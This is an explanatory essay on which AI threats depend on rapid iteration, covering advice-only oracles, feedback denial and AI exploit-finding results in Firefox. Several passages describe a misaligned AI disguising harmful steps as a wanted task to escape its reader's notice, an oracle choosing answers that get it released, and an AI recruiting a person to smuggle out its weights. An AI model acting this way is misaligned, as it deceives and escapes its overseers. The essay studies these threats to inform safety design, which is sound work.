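# Which AI threats depend on rapid trial and error, and which need only one good output

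## What it means for a threat to depend on rapid iteration

People usually sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by subject, such as break-ins to computer networks, biological weapons, mass persuasion, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. They can also be sorted by how many attempts the harm takes. Some threats succeed only after many attempts, each adjusted based on the last, while others need only one output that is good enough.

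A burglar who does not know the code to a keypad lock has almost no chance of guessing it on any one try, so he depends on being able to try again a few seconds later. A forger who wants to cross a border needs only one passport that satisfies one officer, and he cannot try again that evening if the officer spots a flaw. Limiting both men to one attempt would therefore stop the burglar almost every time but change little for the forger.

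The difference matters for one proposal for making powerful AI safer, which is to let it only advise people. In an advice-only channel, an AI produces text for people to read and has no tools, network access or sensors of its own, so it cannot try something and watch what happens. This is meant to achieve feedback denial, which means keeping an AI from learning quickly, or at all, what its outputs led to in the world. Even an AI without tools still learns something from what people type back to it. Feedback denial could help a lot against threats that, like the burglar, depend on rapid trial and error. It helps much less against a single-output threat, in which one answer is enough without any correction.

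### Terms

A threat model describes who causes a harm, by what steps, and with what resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI. It calls for threat models for misuse to cover what the AI can do, what an attacker would do with that ability, and what kind of attacker it would be.

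An attempt is one try at a step, and it either works or fails. Feedback is information about the result of an attempt that can shape the next one. Loop time is the time from making an attempt to being able to make the next one using its result. It is a few seconds for the burglar and more like a year for someone breeding roses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this repeating cycle as "observe-orient-decide-act", and loop time is how long one cycle takes.

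The other pair of terms comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a textbook on feedback systems, defines a closed loop as two or more systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other, and an open loop as the same arrangement with the connection broken. Heating controlled by a thermostat is closed loop, while heating on a timer is open loop because the boiler fires at six whether or not the house is cold. An attacker acts in closed loop when he uses feedback from each attempt, and in open loop when he follows a plan fixed in advance. Engineers like closed loops largely because they cope with uncertainty by measuring the gap between the actual and desired results and correcting for it. Conversely, an attacker who already knows the target very well can do without much feedback.

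### Counting attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the available time divided by the loop time. The expression is standard in AI testing. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a study of how to spend a fixed budget of AI attempts on a set of problems, uses it for the chance of solving any single problem within a given number of tries.

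Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success per attempt. If he makes one attempt a day for a month, or 30 attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once is about 45%. If he can cut the time per attempt to a little over three and a half hours, he can make 200 attempts in the same month, and his chance rises to about 98%. An attacker with a 70% chance per attempt has much less need to iterate, because he will probably succeed on the first attempt and has a 91% chance of succeeding within two. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative and don't describe any particular threat.

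| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 30 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 45% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reading the table from right to left shows the effect of a slower loop. Going from 200 attempts to 30 cuts the overall chance of success by five-sixths for an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt, and by a bit more than half for one with a 2% chance. It makes almost no difference at 70%. An attacker reaches even odds of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.7/p attempts, where p is the chance per attempt. That is 35 attempts at 2% and about 700 at 0.1%.

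Threat models in use contain both p and something close to N. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattack from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It then estimates the uplift on each quantity. Uplift is how much more successful a person or group is at a task with AI help than without it, though in this paper the word also covers a rise in the number of attacks. No single quantity drove the results, and AI help raised both the number and the quality of attacks.

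Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Nine human experts assessed only one of the models, and their estimates varied far more for counts, such as attempts per year, than for probabilities. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a probability cannot exceed one and a count has no upper limit. Even so, the attempt rate, which a slower loop would change, is among the less certain inputs.

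The formula can also overestimate the attacker's chance of success, because he usually doesn't know his p, and an average can hide the possibility that his plan is hopeless. Suppose the 2% is the average of two equally likely cases: either each attempt has a 4% chance, or the plan rests on a mistake and will never work. Two hundred attempts then give him a 50% chance of success rather than 98%, and another thousand would add almost nothing. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that, for repeated attempts by an AI model, the textbook curve is "an upper bound, not a prediction" when attempts at a problem share a hidden success rate that varies. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) similarly warns that forecasts for repeated security assessments are too optimistic when they replace unequal difficulties with an average.

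Something similar happens to an attacker with many targets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines AI models that try each problem in a set many times. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Averaged over the whole set, it shrinks much more slowly, because a tail of very hard problems remains unsolved. An attacker would therefore breach the easy targets early and use most of a large attempt budget on the hard ones, though hacking tests do show gains from larger budgets.

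### Learning from a failure

A bigger omission, with the opposite effect, is that the formula ignores learning from failure. It gives attempt 200 the same chance of success as attempt 1, but real attackers change their approach after a failure. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* states that its version of the formula does not model this adaptation.

How much rapid iteration matters depends on what a failed attempt reveals. A four-digit lock that only opens or stays shut may take 10,000 tries. A lock that confirms each digit in turn takes at most 40, ten for each position. A single random guess has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of opening either lock. *The Architecture of Complexity*, a 1962 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search would take 50 billion billion tries on average, but if the safe is defective and each dial clicks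 at its correct setting, about 500 will do. Simon concludes that whatever makes a search selective, in problem solving or in evolution, amounts to some kind of feedback from the environment.

Feedback matters most when a plan has many steps. If each step of a fifty-step plan works 95% of the time, an attacker who can't tell whether a step has worked will complete the plan about 8% of the time. An attacker with the same skill at each step who can see a step fail and repeat it once will complete it about 88% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and assume that a failed step does no lasting damage.

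Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI systems fail on long tasks in roughly this way. An agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks by itself, would run a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task takes a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew longer by a fixed amount, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The data came from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a wider gap, with tasks at the 80% level four to six times shorter than those at the 50% level.

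Ord has since changed his mind and thinks that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success curves drawn across many tasks cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent decline. On either view, longer plans are less likely to succeed the first time, and the dispute is over how fast the odds fall. METR's researchers also read through failed runs and had the impression that agents still struggled without clear feedback loops, but that was in early 2025 and the models have changed a great deal since.

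It also matters whether a failure wipes out earlier work. Simon describes two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts. The first has to start over whenever a customer interrupts him. The second builds stable units of about ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. A burglar who gets through the garden gate but fails at the front door can come back and try the door again, while a con man whose victim calls the police loses all his earlier work.

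Loop time matters less when attempts can run in parallel. If each try at a lock takes a day, a lone burglar could need 10,000 days, or 27 years, for the lock that only opens or stays shut, and 40 days for the one that confirms each digit. With enough helpers and 10,000 copies of the first lock, all with the same code, he would have the code in a day, because no try depends on the result of another. Ten copies of the second lock would take him up to four days, because he needs each digit before he can test the next. We can account for this by multiplying N by the number of attempts that run at once. A safety measure that slows every loop but doesn't limit the number of parallel attempts may do very little against blind search.

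Extra attempts are also useless to someone who cannot recognise a success. The burglar knows he has succeeded because the door opens, but a forger with 200 draft passports may have one that would pass and not know which it is. Bay and Yearick describe this problem in AI models that answer the same question many times. The chance that at least one answer is right keeps rising with the number of tries, but without a checker, the accuracy of choosing the most common answer soon stops improving and can fall. Reliable checkers exist for a few kinds of work: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof-checking program, and sums with an answer key. For other work, most available checks measure only a proxy for correctness, so a wrong answer can pass them.

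### Offline rehearsal

If the forger gets the same model of passport scanner that the border police use, he can run all 200 drafts through it at home, fix what it flags, and carry the best one to the airport. This is offline rehearsal, which means testing on a copy or simulation of the target so that the attacker touches the real target rarely or only once. The attacker uses feedback from the copy (closed loop) to prepare an attempt on the real target that doesn't rely on feedback (open loop).

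Password guessing is the best-documented threat that depends on rapid iteration. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, requires services to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The rule protects the account only by limiting the number of attempts, since it doesn't make the code harder to guess.

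The cap on guesses disappears once an attacker steals the service's file of password hashes. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. The attacker can't read the password from it, but he can scramble a guess the same way and check whether the two match. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, attackers can now compute many billions of hashes per second, with no rate limit. *Pushing on String*, by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, roughly estimates that an attacker can make at most about a million guesses per account against the live server, and about a hundred trillion against a stolen file. It also cites a study of Carnegie Mellon University passwords, chosen under a strict policy, in which 48% were guessed within a hundred trillion tries. An attacker who finds a password this way may need trillions of guesses, but he makes them all without contacting the live server and then logs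 in on the first try.

*Pushing on String* argues that guessing passwords on a live server and guessing them against a stolen password file call for different defences. If a password is strong enough for the live server but too weak for a stolen file, making it somewhat stronger doesn't help. Similarly, for other threats, limiting attempts against the real target doesn't stop an attacker who can test attempts on a good copy.

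Password guessing is unusually easy to rehearse because the attacker's copy is exact. A guess that matches the stolen hash will work on the site, unless the user has since changed the password. A forger who tests a document on his own scanner is still not prepared for an officer who asks where he is staying. Rehearsal raises the chance of success on the real attempt only to the extent that the copy resembles the target. It also has its own loop time.

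### Whether the reader wants the harm

So far the attacker has been one person who tries something, observes the result and tries again. When an AI can only advise, this loop needs a human relay, a person who carries out the advice and reports the result to the AI. How well that works depends a good deal on who wants to cause the harm.

Misuse is harm sought by the person using the AI. With a misaligned AI, the harm is one that the AI pursues against its users' wishes. Shah and colleagues put the contrast in terms of the adversary, who is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. (They define both against the intent of the developer, a difference that has little effect on how feedback travels.)

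In misuse, the person relaying results to the AI does so willingly because they want the thing to work. They describe what went wrong, copy out the error message, answer the AI's questions, and come back the next day with another result. This feedback loop runs at human speed, which may be slow, but the results still reach the AI.

The person reading a misaligned AI's output does not share its aim, so the AI would have to disguise each step as part of a task the reader does want done. The reader's reports would be about that task, and the AI might never learn whether its hidden aim had advanced. Failure is also more serious for the AI than for a malicious user, because a reader who notices something odd can stop or warn others, which may end all further attempts. A misaligned AI should therefore get fewer tries than a malicious user working through the same channel, and learn less from each.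 It probably has a better chance with plans that work on the first try.

These cases can overlap. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. That person would be a willing relay for the AI.

There may also be a trade-off between the two dangers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that giving an AI less agency reduces the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse, because the AI is then less of an obstacle to a user with bad intentions. This trade-off may not fully apply to an advice-only channel, because removing an AI's means of acting is not quite the same as reducing its agency. The possibility is still reason enough to judge the channel separately for each danger.

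### Four questions for any threat

1. How likely is success first time? For a plan with many steps, this means the chance of getting through all of them without a correction.
2. What does the attacker learn from a failure? He may learn only that it failed, or he may learn which step went wrong. He may also find that the failure has cost him the chance to try again.
3. How long is the loop, and how many attempts can run at once?
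4. Can the attacker rehearse offline? If he can, the answer to the first question should be his chance of success after the rehearsal, which depends on how closely the copy matches the target.

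## What an advice-only channel withholds, and how results still reach the AI

A man's boiler keeps cutting out, so he describes the fault to an AI that can only write back. The AI suggests topping up the water pressure. He reads this in the morning, decides it sounds safe, and turns the valve that evening. The next morning the boiler is off again and the gauge has dropped to 0.4 bar. If he replies to the AI at all, he may say only that the boiler has stopped again.

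An AI wired to the valve and the gauge could have topped up the pressure itself, checked it every few seconds, and inferred a leak from the steady fall. The advice-only channel reduces each of these abilities.

| Stage | What the AI loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Question in | The choice of what to look at | Whatever the person thinks to mention |
| Text out | Direct action | The full content of the answer |
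| Person reads and decides | Volume, and any certainty that someone will follow the advice | The influence of a good or convincing answer |
| Person acts | Speed and precision | The person's own skills, money and access |
| Person observes | Raw observations | What the person notices |
| Person reports, perhaps | Every result that the person leaves out | A summary, a photo or a pasted error message |

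An advice-only channel mainly restricts the information that returns to the AI. The reader still gets the full answer and may be able to do a great deal with it. For example, an AI without tools that advises a network administrator can, in effect, use the administrator's access, as long as the administrator agrees with the advice.

### Oracles

AI researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong. The entry reports that Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act. It also notes that an oracle still interacts with the world through the questions it receives and the answers it gives.

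In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the danger comes from an oracle's answers. They suppose that the oracle is extremely intelligent and its box is perfect, so it can affect the world only through what people read. They also suppose that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and that release earns the highest possible reward, the score the system works to maximise. An ordinary oracle would then always give an answer that leads to its release, so they propose two designs that would avoid doing this.

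### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. Suppose people ask it to predict a company's profit next quarter. After the oracle produces a figure, a random draw determines whether they see it. Usually they do, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the system hides the figure from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event. An automatic process then waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle for being close.

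Let F be the real profit, o the oracle's answer, and ε the probability of an erasure. The score S(F, o) might be −(F − o)², which is highest when the answer is exactly right. Then

expected reward = ε × (average of S(F, o) over the cases with an erasure)

The factor ε scales the reward for every answer equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. With this score, the best answer is the average value of F when an erasure happens. The answer cannot influence F in those cases, because nobody sees it. The escape answer gains the oracle nothing, because the reward is fixed at zero if people read it, and they won't release anything if they don't.

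Under this design, the oracle therefore gets no reward for the effects of its published answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram of the design. In the diagram, the actual state of the world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

The oracle still gets feedback on its hidden answers, and people can still tell it how the published ones turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow people to start a new oracle with further questions as soon as the last one has shut down, so a user could describe yesterday's failed attempt in today's question. Results can reach an AI either through its reward, which shapes what it aims at, or through the text of a question, which shapes only the next answer. The counterfactual oracle blocks rewards for published answers, but it doesn't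 stop people from reporting results in their questions.

This scheme also makes the oracle much less useful. Every question needs an outcome that a machine can measure when nobody has seen the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people would have to commit to testing the treatment whenever the answer was erased. They also could not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle would also learn slowly. If one answer in 100 were erased, it would need about 500,000 questions to collect 5,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world that the system uses for planning.

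Another drawback is that the answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers reacted to published forecasts. One company would make 6 if the forecast stayed hidden, but 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but never did for published ones.

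The safety argument assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer and that training produces the intended kind of system. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) lists several problems that the design leaves open, including that training might produce a model that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. A commenter on the post added that several groups might each run their own counterfactual oracle. When one group's answer is erased, the public still reads the others, so each oracle would learn from a world that the other oracles had influenced. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer, but only to the degree that the design makes them blind to the consequences of their predictions.

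### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list that people have approved in advance. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no". An answer that would help the oracle escape may exist, but the oracle can't give it unless it's on the list.

This design withholds very little feedback about results from the oracle. People always see the answer, act on it, watch what happens, and reward the oracle accordingly. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle picks the share that will do best over the coming week. At the end of the week, its reward ranges from 0 for picking the worst performer to 1 for picking the best.

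The design limits how much information the oracle can output. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits. A piece of computer code 125 characters long takes up 1,000 bits in the usual encoding, so an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" would need 1,000 answers to transmit it.

People can undo this protection by combining answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question whose answer takes ten bits (1,024 possibilities), when people trust messages of no more than five bits. People could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle its reward before asking for the rest. If they can check only the whole, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle rewarded over many questions poses the same problem, so its reward must depend only on its next answer. Checking each part separately also takes time.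 Ten yes-or-no answers would take ten weeks if each check took a week.

The main limitation of a low-bandwidth oracle is that the right answer must already be on its list. It can choose among research projects, but it can't propose a new one or explain its choice. Judging the choice can also be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's project together with one picked at random, and rewarding the oracle based on the difference in their results.

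### Scientist AI

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs assume an oracle that would escape if it could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, an oracle intended to have no such goal. It would generate theories that explain a body of data and use them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Bengio's team argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and a means of acting. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits action to giving probabilities, and is meant to prevent goals from forming.

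The 2025 version restricts feedback in two ways. The system has no memory between questions, so the same question asked twice gets the same result. It also trains on a fixed set of data and never interacts with the outside world during training.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the second restriction more precisely. Training must not reward the system for what its answers bring about. Developers also cannot choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how they performed after release, because that would also select for effects on the world. They can use observed outcomes only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run.

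The system still learns the results. In the 2025 paper's research cycle, the AI proposes an informative experiment, people carry it out, and the new observations are added to the data. The plan relies on people to pass results to the AI, but it keeps outcomes out of the reward.

Scientist AI is still largely a proposal. Bengio and Richardson's team prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but the proof rests on assumptions that nobody has yet confirmed in a working system, including that training doesn't happen to favour the rare dangerous versions. The team give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that turns raw text into suitable training data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger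 agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents.

### Five ways back

Results can return to an advice-only AI by at least five routes. The loop times below are rough estimates for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Route | Estimated loop time | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| A human relay in one chat | 5 minutes to several days | What the person notices and copies out |
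| Memory across sessions | Hours to weeks | Notes or transcripts of earlier attempts |
| Many users of the same advice | Days to weeks | A large number of uneven reports |
| Software that feeds outputs back | Seconds to minutes | The raw result of each attempt |
| Later training on outcomes | Weeks to a year | A changed model |

When a person relays results to an AI, the quality of the report varies as much as its speed. Someone debugging a program can paste in the entire error message, which gives the AI almost everything it would have seen for itself. Someone asking about a boiler, by contrast, has to notice the gauge and realise that it matters. A good AI adviser can recover some of the missing information with a question or two, such as what the gauge reads.

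**Memory** gives the AI no new observations, but it keeps old ones from being lost. If the AI forgets everything between sessions, the person relaying results has to supply the history each time, and a long project may depend on how well that person keeps notes. A user can get around a ban on memory by saving the conversation and pasting it into the next one. The 2025 Scientist AI paper acknowledges that feeding the system's own outputs and new observations into the next question would turn it into an agent.

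**Many users.** If a thousand people ask about the same boiler fault, the AI's advice gets a thousand trials in parallel. By default, each user's report stays in their own chat and helps only them. The reports become feedback on the advice in general once someone pools them. For example, a developer might review the conversations, or users might compare notes on a public forum that the AI can later read. As with the two locks, parallel trials help a blind search much more than a long chain of corrections.

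**Software.** A user with some programming skill can write a short script that sends the AI a question, carries out the answer on a computer, and returns the result as the next question. The 2025 paper also describes a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then does it. Code like this, which gives a model tools or a sequence of steps, is called scaffolding. Even if the developer gave the AI no tools, the user's script supplies them, and the loop runs at machine speed.

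An advice-only channel therefore has to restrict what the user can do as well as what the AI can do. A provider could, for instance, offer no automated access and cap the number of messages per hour. A cap of three an hour would limit a script to one attempt every 20 minutes, though a user with ten accounts could run ten loops at once.

Scaffolding can also include safeguards. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a software agent proposes installing a patch and a Scientist AI predictor forecasts the consequences. Bengio and Richardson's team accept that a system like this may be an agent overall even if its predictor is not.

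**Later training.** Developers can train a new model on records of what users did and how it turned out. This is too slow to help with a particular attempt, but it reaches every later user. Of the five routes, only this one can change the model's goals, which is why the oracle designs and Scientist AI concentrate on it. A malicious user gets little from it unless the records cover his problem.

### Fifty corrections

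Suppose a task needs 50 corrections, each of which depends on the result of the one before. An AI with direct access takes one minute for each. An attentive relay takes 20 minutes to read the advice, try it and report back. An occasional relay does this once a day.

| Access | Time per correction | Time for 50 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| Attentive relay | 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
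| Occasional relay | 1 day | 50 days |

With the attentive relay, less than an hour of work takes about two working days. This would frustrate someone who had only an afternoon, but it would hardly stop a determined person. With the occasional relay, the same work takes seven weeks. If the opportunity closes after two weeks, the relay will have made only 14 of the 50 corrections.

Imperfect reports add to the delay. If one report in five leaves out the detail that the AI needs, the task takes about 63 rounds on average, or 21 hours for the attentive relay. A bigger problem is that relays give up. With a 2% chance of stopping after each round, a relay has only a 36% chance of getting through all 50 rounds. Likewise, if a misaligned AI's reader has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong in each round, the AI has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 rounds unnoticed.

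The AI can recover some of the lost time by writing a guide that gives the next step for each likely result, instead of sending one instruction at a time. If one message covers five corrections, the occasional relay might finish in 10 days. This works when the AI can predict the possible results. A five-step guide has to cover 32 paths if each step has two possible results, which a patient person could follow, but 100,000 if each step has ten. A more knowledgeable AI can rule out more paths in advance, so the slowdown probably shrinks as models improve.

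### Whether the reader makes it an agent again

In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that anyone who runs the experiments Scientist AI suggests, or acts on its advice in any way, makes it an agent. On this view, removing the AI's tools accomplishes little, because a person who follows its advice does what the tools would have done.

Another participant replied that what matters is how the AI came to give its answers. A powerful agent selects outputs to bring about an outcome, and it would change them if people tried to prevent that outcome. An oracle's answers depend on what is true, and it doesn't adjust them to compensate if readers respond in a way that changes the outcome. The participant accepted that using scaffolding to run an oracle in a loop could create dangerous agency, but thought asking it for a plan was much less worrying.

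The participant who defended the distinction also described a range of training methods, from a system that takes many actions per second and trains for years on a company's share price to one that trains only on the quality of its outputs, regardless of their effects. Training with tighter feedback and on longer-term outcomes makes a dangerous agent more likely. Someone else objected that agency is useful, so a less agentic system might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring some of the agency back.

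Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubts that an oracle can be free of goals. According to LessWrong's summary, he argues that finding correct beliefs among countless wrong ones is already a kind of goal, and that more computing power would help achieve it. If he is right, an oracle could have reasons to manipulate its reader even if its developers never intended it to. The Scientist AI proposal is largely an attempt to show that training can avoid this, but no working system has yet shown whether it can.

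The commenter who said that acting on advice creates an agent is partly right, because a person who keeps reporting results to the AI lets the pair correct mistakes that the AI alone could not. But the pair isn't necessarily as dangerous as an AI with direct access. In the 50-correction example, the pair is 20 times slower at best and 1,440 times slower with the occasional relay, and it may never finish. Human judgement adds a further limit if the reader doesn't want the harm, but a malicious reader can remove most of the delay by writing a script.

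Delay and filtering also don't help when the reader needs only one answer. One participant gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it. That code can do damage without any results getting back to the oracle, and the only check left is whether the person understands the code before switching the robot on.

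## Developing software exploits and breaking into networks

Suppose a vending machine jams whenever someone presses two of its buttons at once. The jam is a crash, a failure the makers did not intend. The fault that causes it is a vulnerability if someone could use it to do harm, such as by getting drinks without paying, and an exploit is a worked-out method for doing so. In software, an exploit is usually a file, web page or short program that uses a flaw to make someone else's computer do what the attacker wants.

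Most crashes are far from being exploits. A web browser handles each page inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to find a way out. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, written by Firefox engineers at Mozilla, explains that real attackers generally have to chain several exploits to get through such layers.

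Finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit both take the same kind of trial and error. The attacker reads the code, suspects a flaw, writes a test that should trigger it, runs the test, reads the result, and changes the test or drops the idea. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents do this in tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An agent gets a program and its source code inside a container, an isolated software environment with no internet connection. It runs the program to check each suspicion, repeats this as often as it needs to, and ends by either reporting a bug or concluding that there is none.

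Little in this loop slows an attacker down. A test often takes seconds or minutes, and many copies can run at once. A failed test does the attacker little harm, because it only breaks their own copy, and the error message often helps show what went wrong. Success is also easy to recognise for flaws in how a program handles memory, because standard tools detect them automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of such bugs in Firefox, and all 112 were real, though some did not affect security. In its March 2026 account of that project, Anthropic calls these detection tools "task verifiers" and says they let an agent keep revising until it succeeds.

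In the same project, Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox flaw after 20 minutes. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked that flaw and filed a report, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed Firefox.

### Reading code and running it

An AI that can only advise can still read source code, so how much this restriction limits it depends on how much running tests would add. Mozilla has tried using AI to find flaws both with and without running tests. Its engineers first had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky parts of Firefox's code and report possible flaws. The models raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use the method at scale. Generating a plausible but wrong report takes almost no effort, but an engineer may need hours to reject it.

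Mozilla later built a system in which models write and run their own tests. An agent that suspects a flaw now has to produce a test case that reproduces it, which filters out speculative reports. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and using Mozilla's system, the model found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Because Mozilla rates severity mostly by the type of crash and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could use the bug, these figures count bugs rather than exploits.

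The models improved over the same period, and Mozilla credits both the better models and the tests. Mythos Preview is far more capable than GPT-4 and might have raised fewer false alarms even if it had only read the code. Mozilla's experience fits the view that running tests matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It describes a system of AI agents in which one plans the next step of an exploit, another runs it in an isolated environment, and another interprets the output and suggests changes. The full system solved 59.1% of CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles. Without feedback from running code, it solved 17.5%, about 70% fewer, but that still means a meaningful minority of the puzzles didn't need the feedback.

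That drop may be larger than the one an advice-only channel would cause. He and colleagues designed their system around running code, so it may cope worse without feedback than a system built only to read. It also had no human to run the tests and paste back the results. CyBench is also now easy for the best models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles it was given on each of ten tries. A stronger model may need fewer corrections on the same puzzle, so its performance may drop less without feedback.

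Some kinds of feedback are also much less useful than others, and can help less than knowing what to look for. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, starting from the published fixes. They could run tests throughout. Removing their debugger, a tool for looking inside a program as it runs, changed their success rate by at most one percentage point. Removing the written explanations that came with the fixes cut the stronger configuration's success rate from 56% to 39%.

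The agents could partly replace interaction with reading. When the researchers removed some of the command-line tools for controlling the kernel, the agents read more source code and ran fewer commands on the test machine. Success fell from 56% to 46% in the stronger configuration and rose from 47% to 50% in the weaker one, but either change could have been due to chance. The researchers also examined 13 flaws that no agent reproduced. The agents had misunderstood eight of them, and more tests don't help much when the attacker is testing the wrong idea.

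Feedback is more useful when the attacker chooses the next test well. A fuzzer, the traditional automated tool for this work, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzzer called SyzDirect reproduced 42 of the 100 bugs in an older collection of kernel bugs, taking nearly 12 hours on average when it succeeded. The stronger AI agent reproduced 57 of the 85 bugs that the researchers could still rebuild, in an average of 17 minutes. Both ran tests on a copy of the kernel, but the agent could first read the code and use it to choose its tests.

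### Fewer attempts for each exploit

Stronger models also need fewer attempts. In early 2026, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for now-fixed flaws that the model had found in Firefox 147. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues then gave the same task to Mythos Preview, which wrote 181 working exploits and got partway on another 29.

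That second test involved 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, according to Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview. The test program imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the sandbox and some other defences. An attacker would need at least one more exploit to take control of a real user's computer. Anthropic published results for newer models in September 2026.

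| Model | Working exploits | Attempts per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 in several hundred attempts | Over 100 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 in 250 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 in 250 | 1.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 in 250 | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 in 250 | 1.02 |

At these rates, someone using Opus 4.6 would have less than a 10% chance of getting an exploit in ten attempts, while someone using Mythos 5.1 would rarely need a second attempt. A cap on attempts that seemed strict in February would have provided very little protection by September.

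However, the attempts were far from independent, because almost every success by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. Anthropic also ran a version of the test without those two bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's chart appears to show that the share of attempts producing a full exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. If that's right, the 181 successes mainly show that the model could reliably recognise and use two highly exploitable bugs. An attacker needs only one such bug, but the result is weaker evidence about targets where every bug is hard to exploit.

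Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better after Anthropic removed the two bugs. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had also seen them as promising but couldn't exploit them, and had spent its effort on them instead of trying others.

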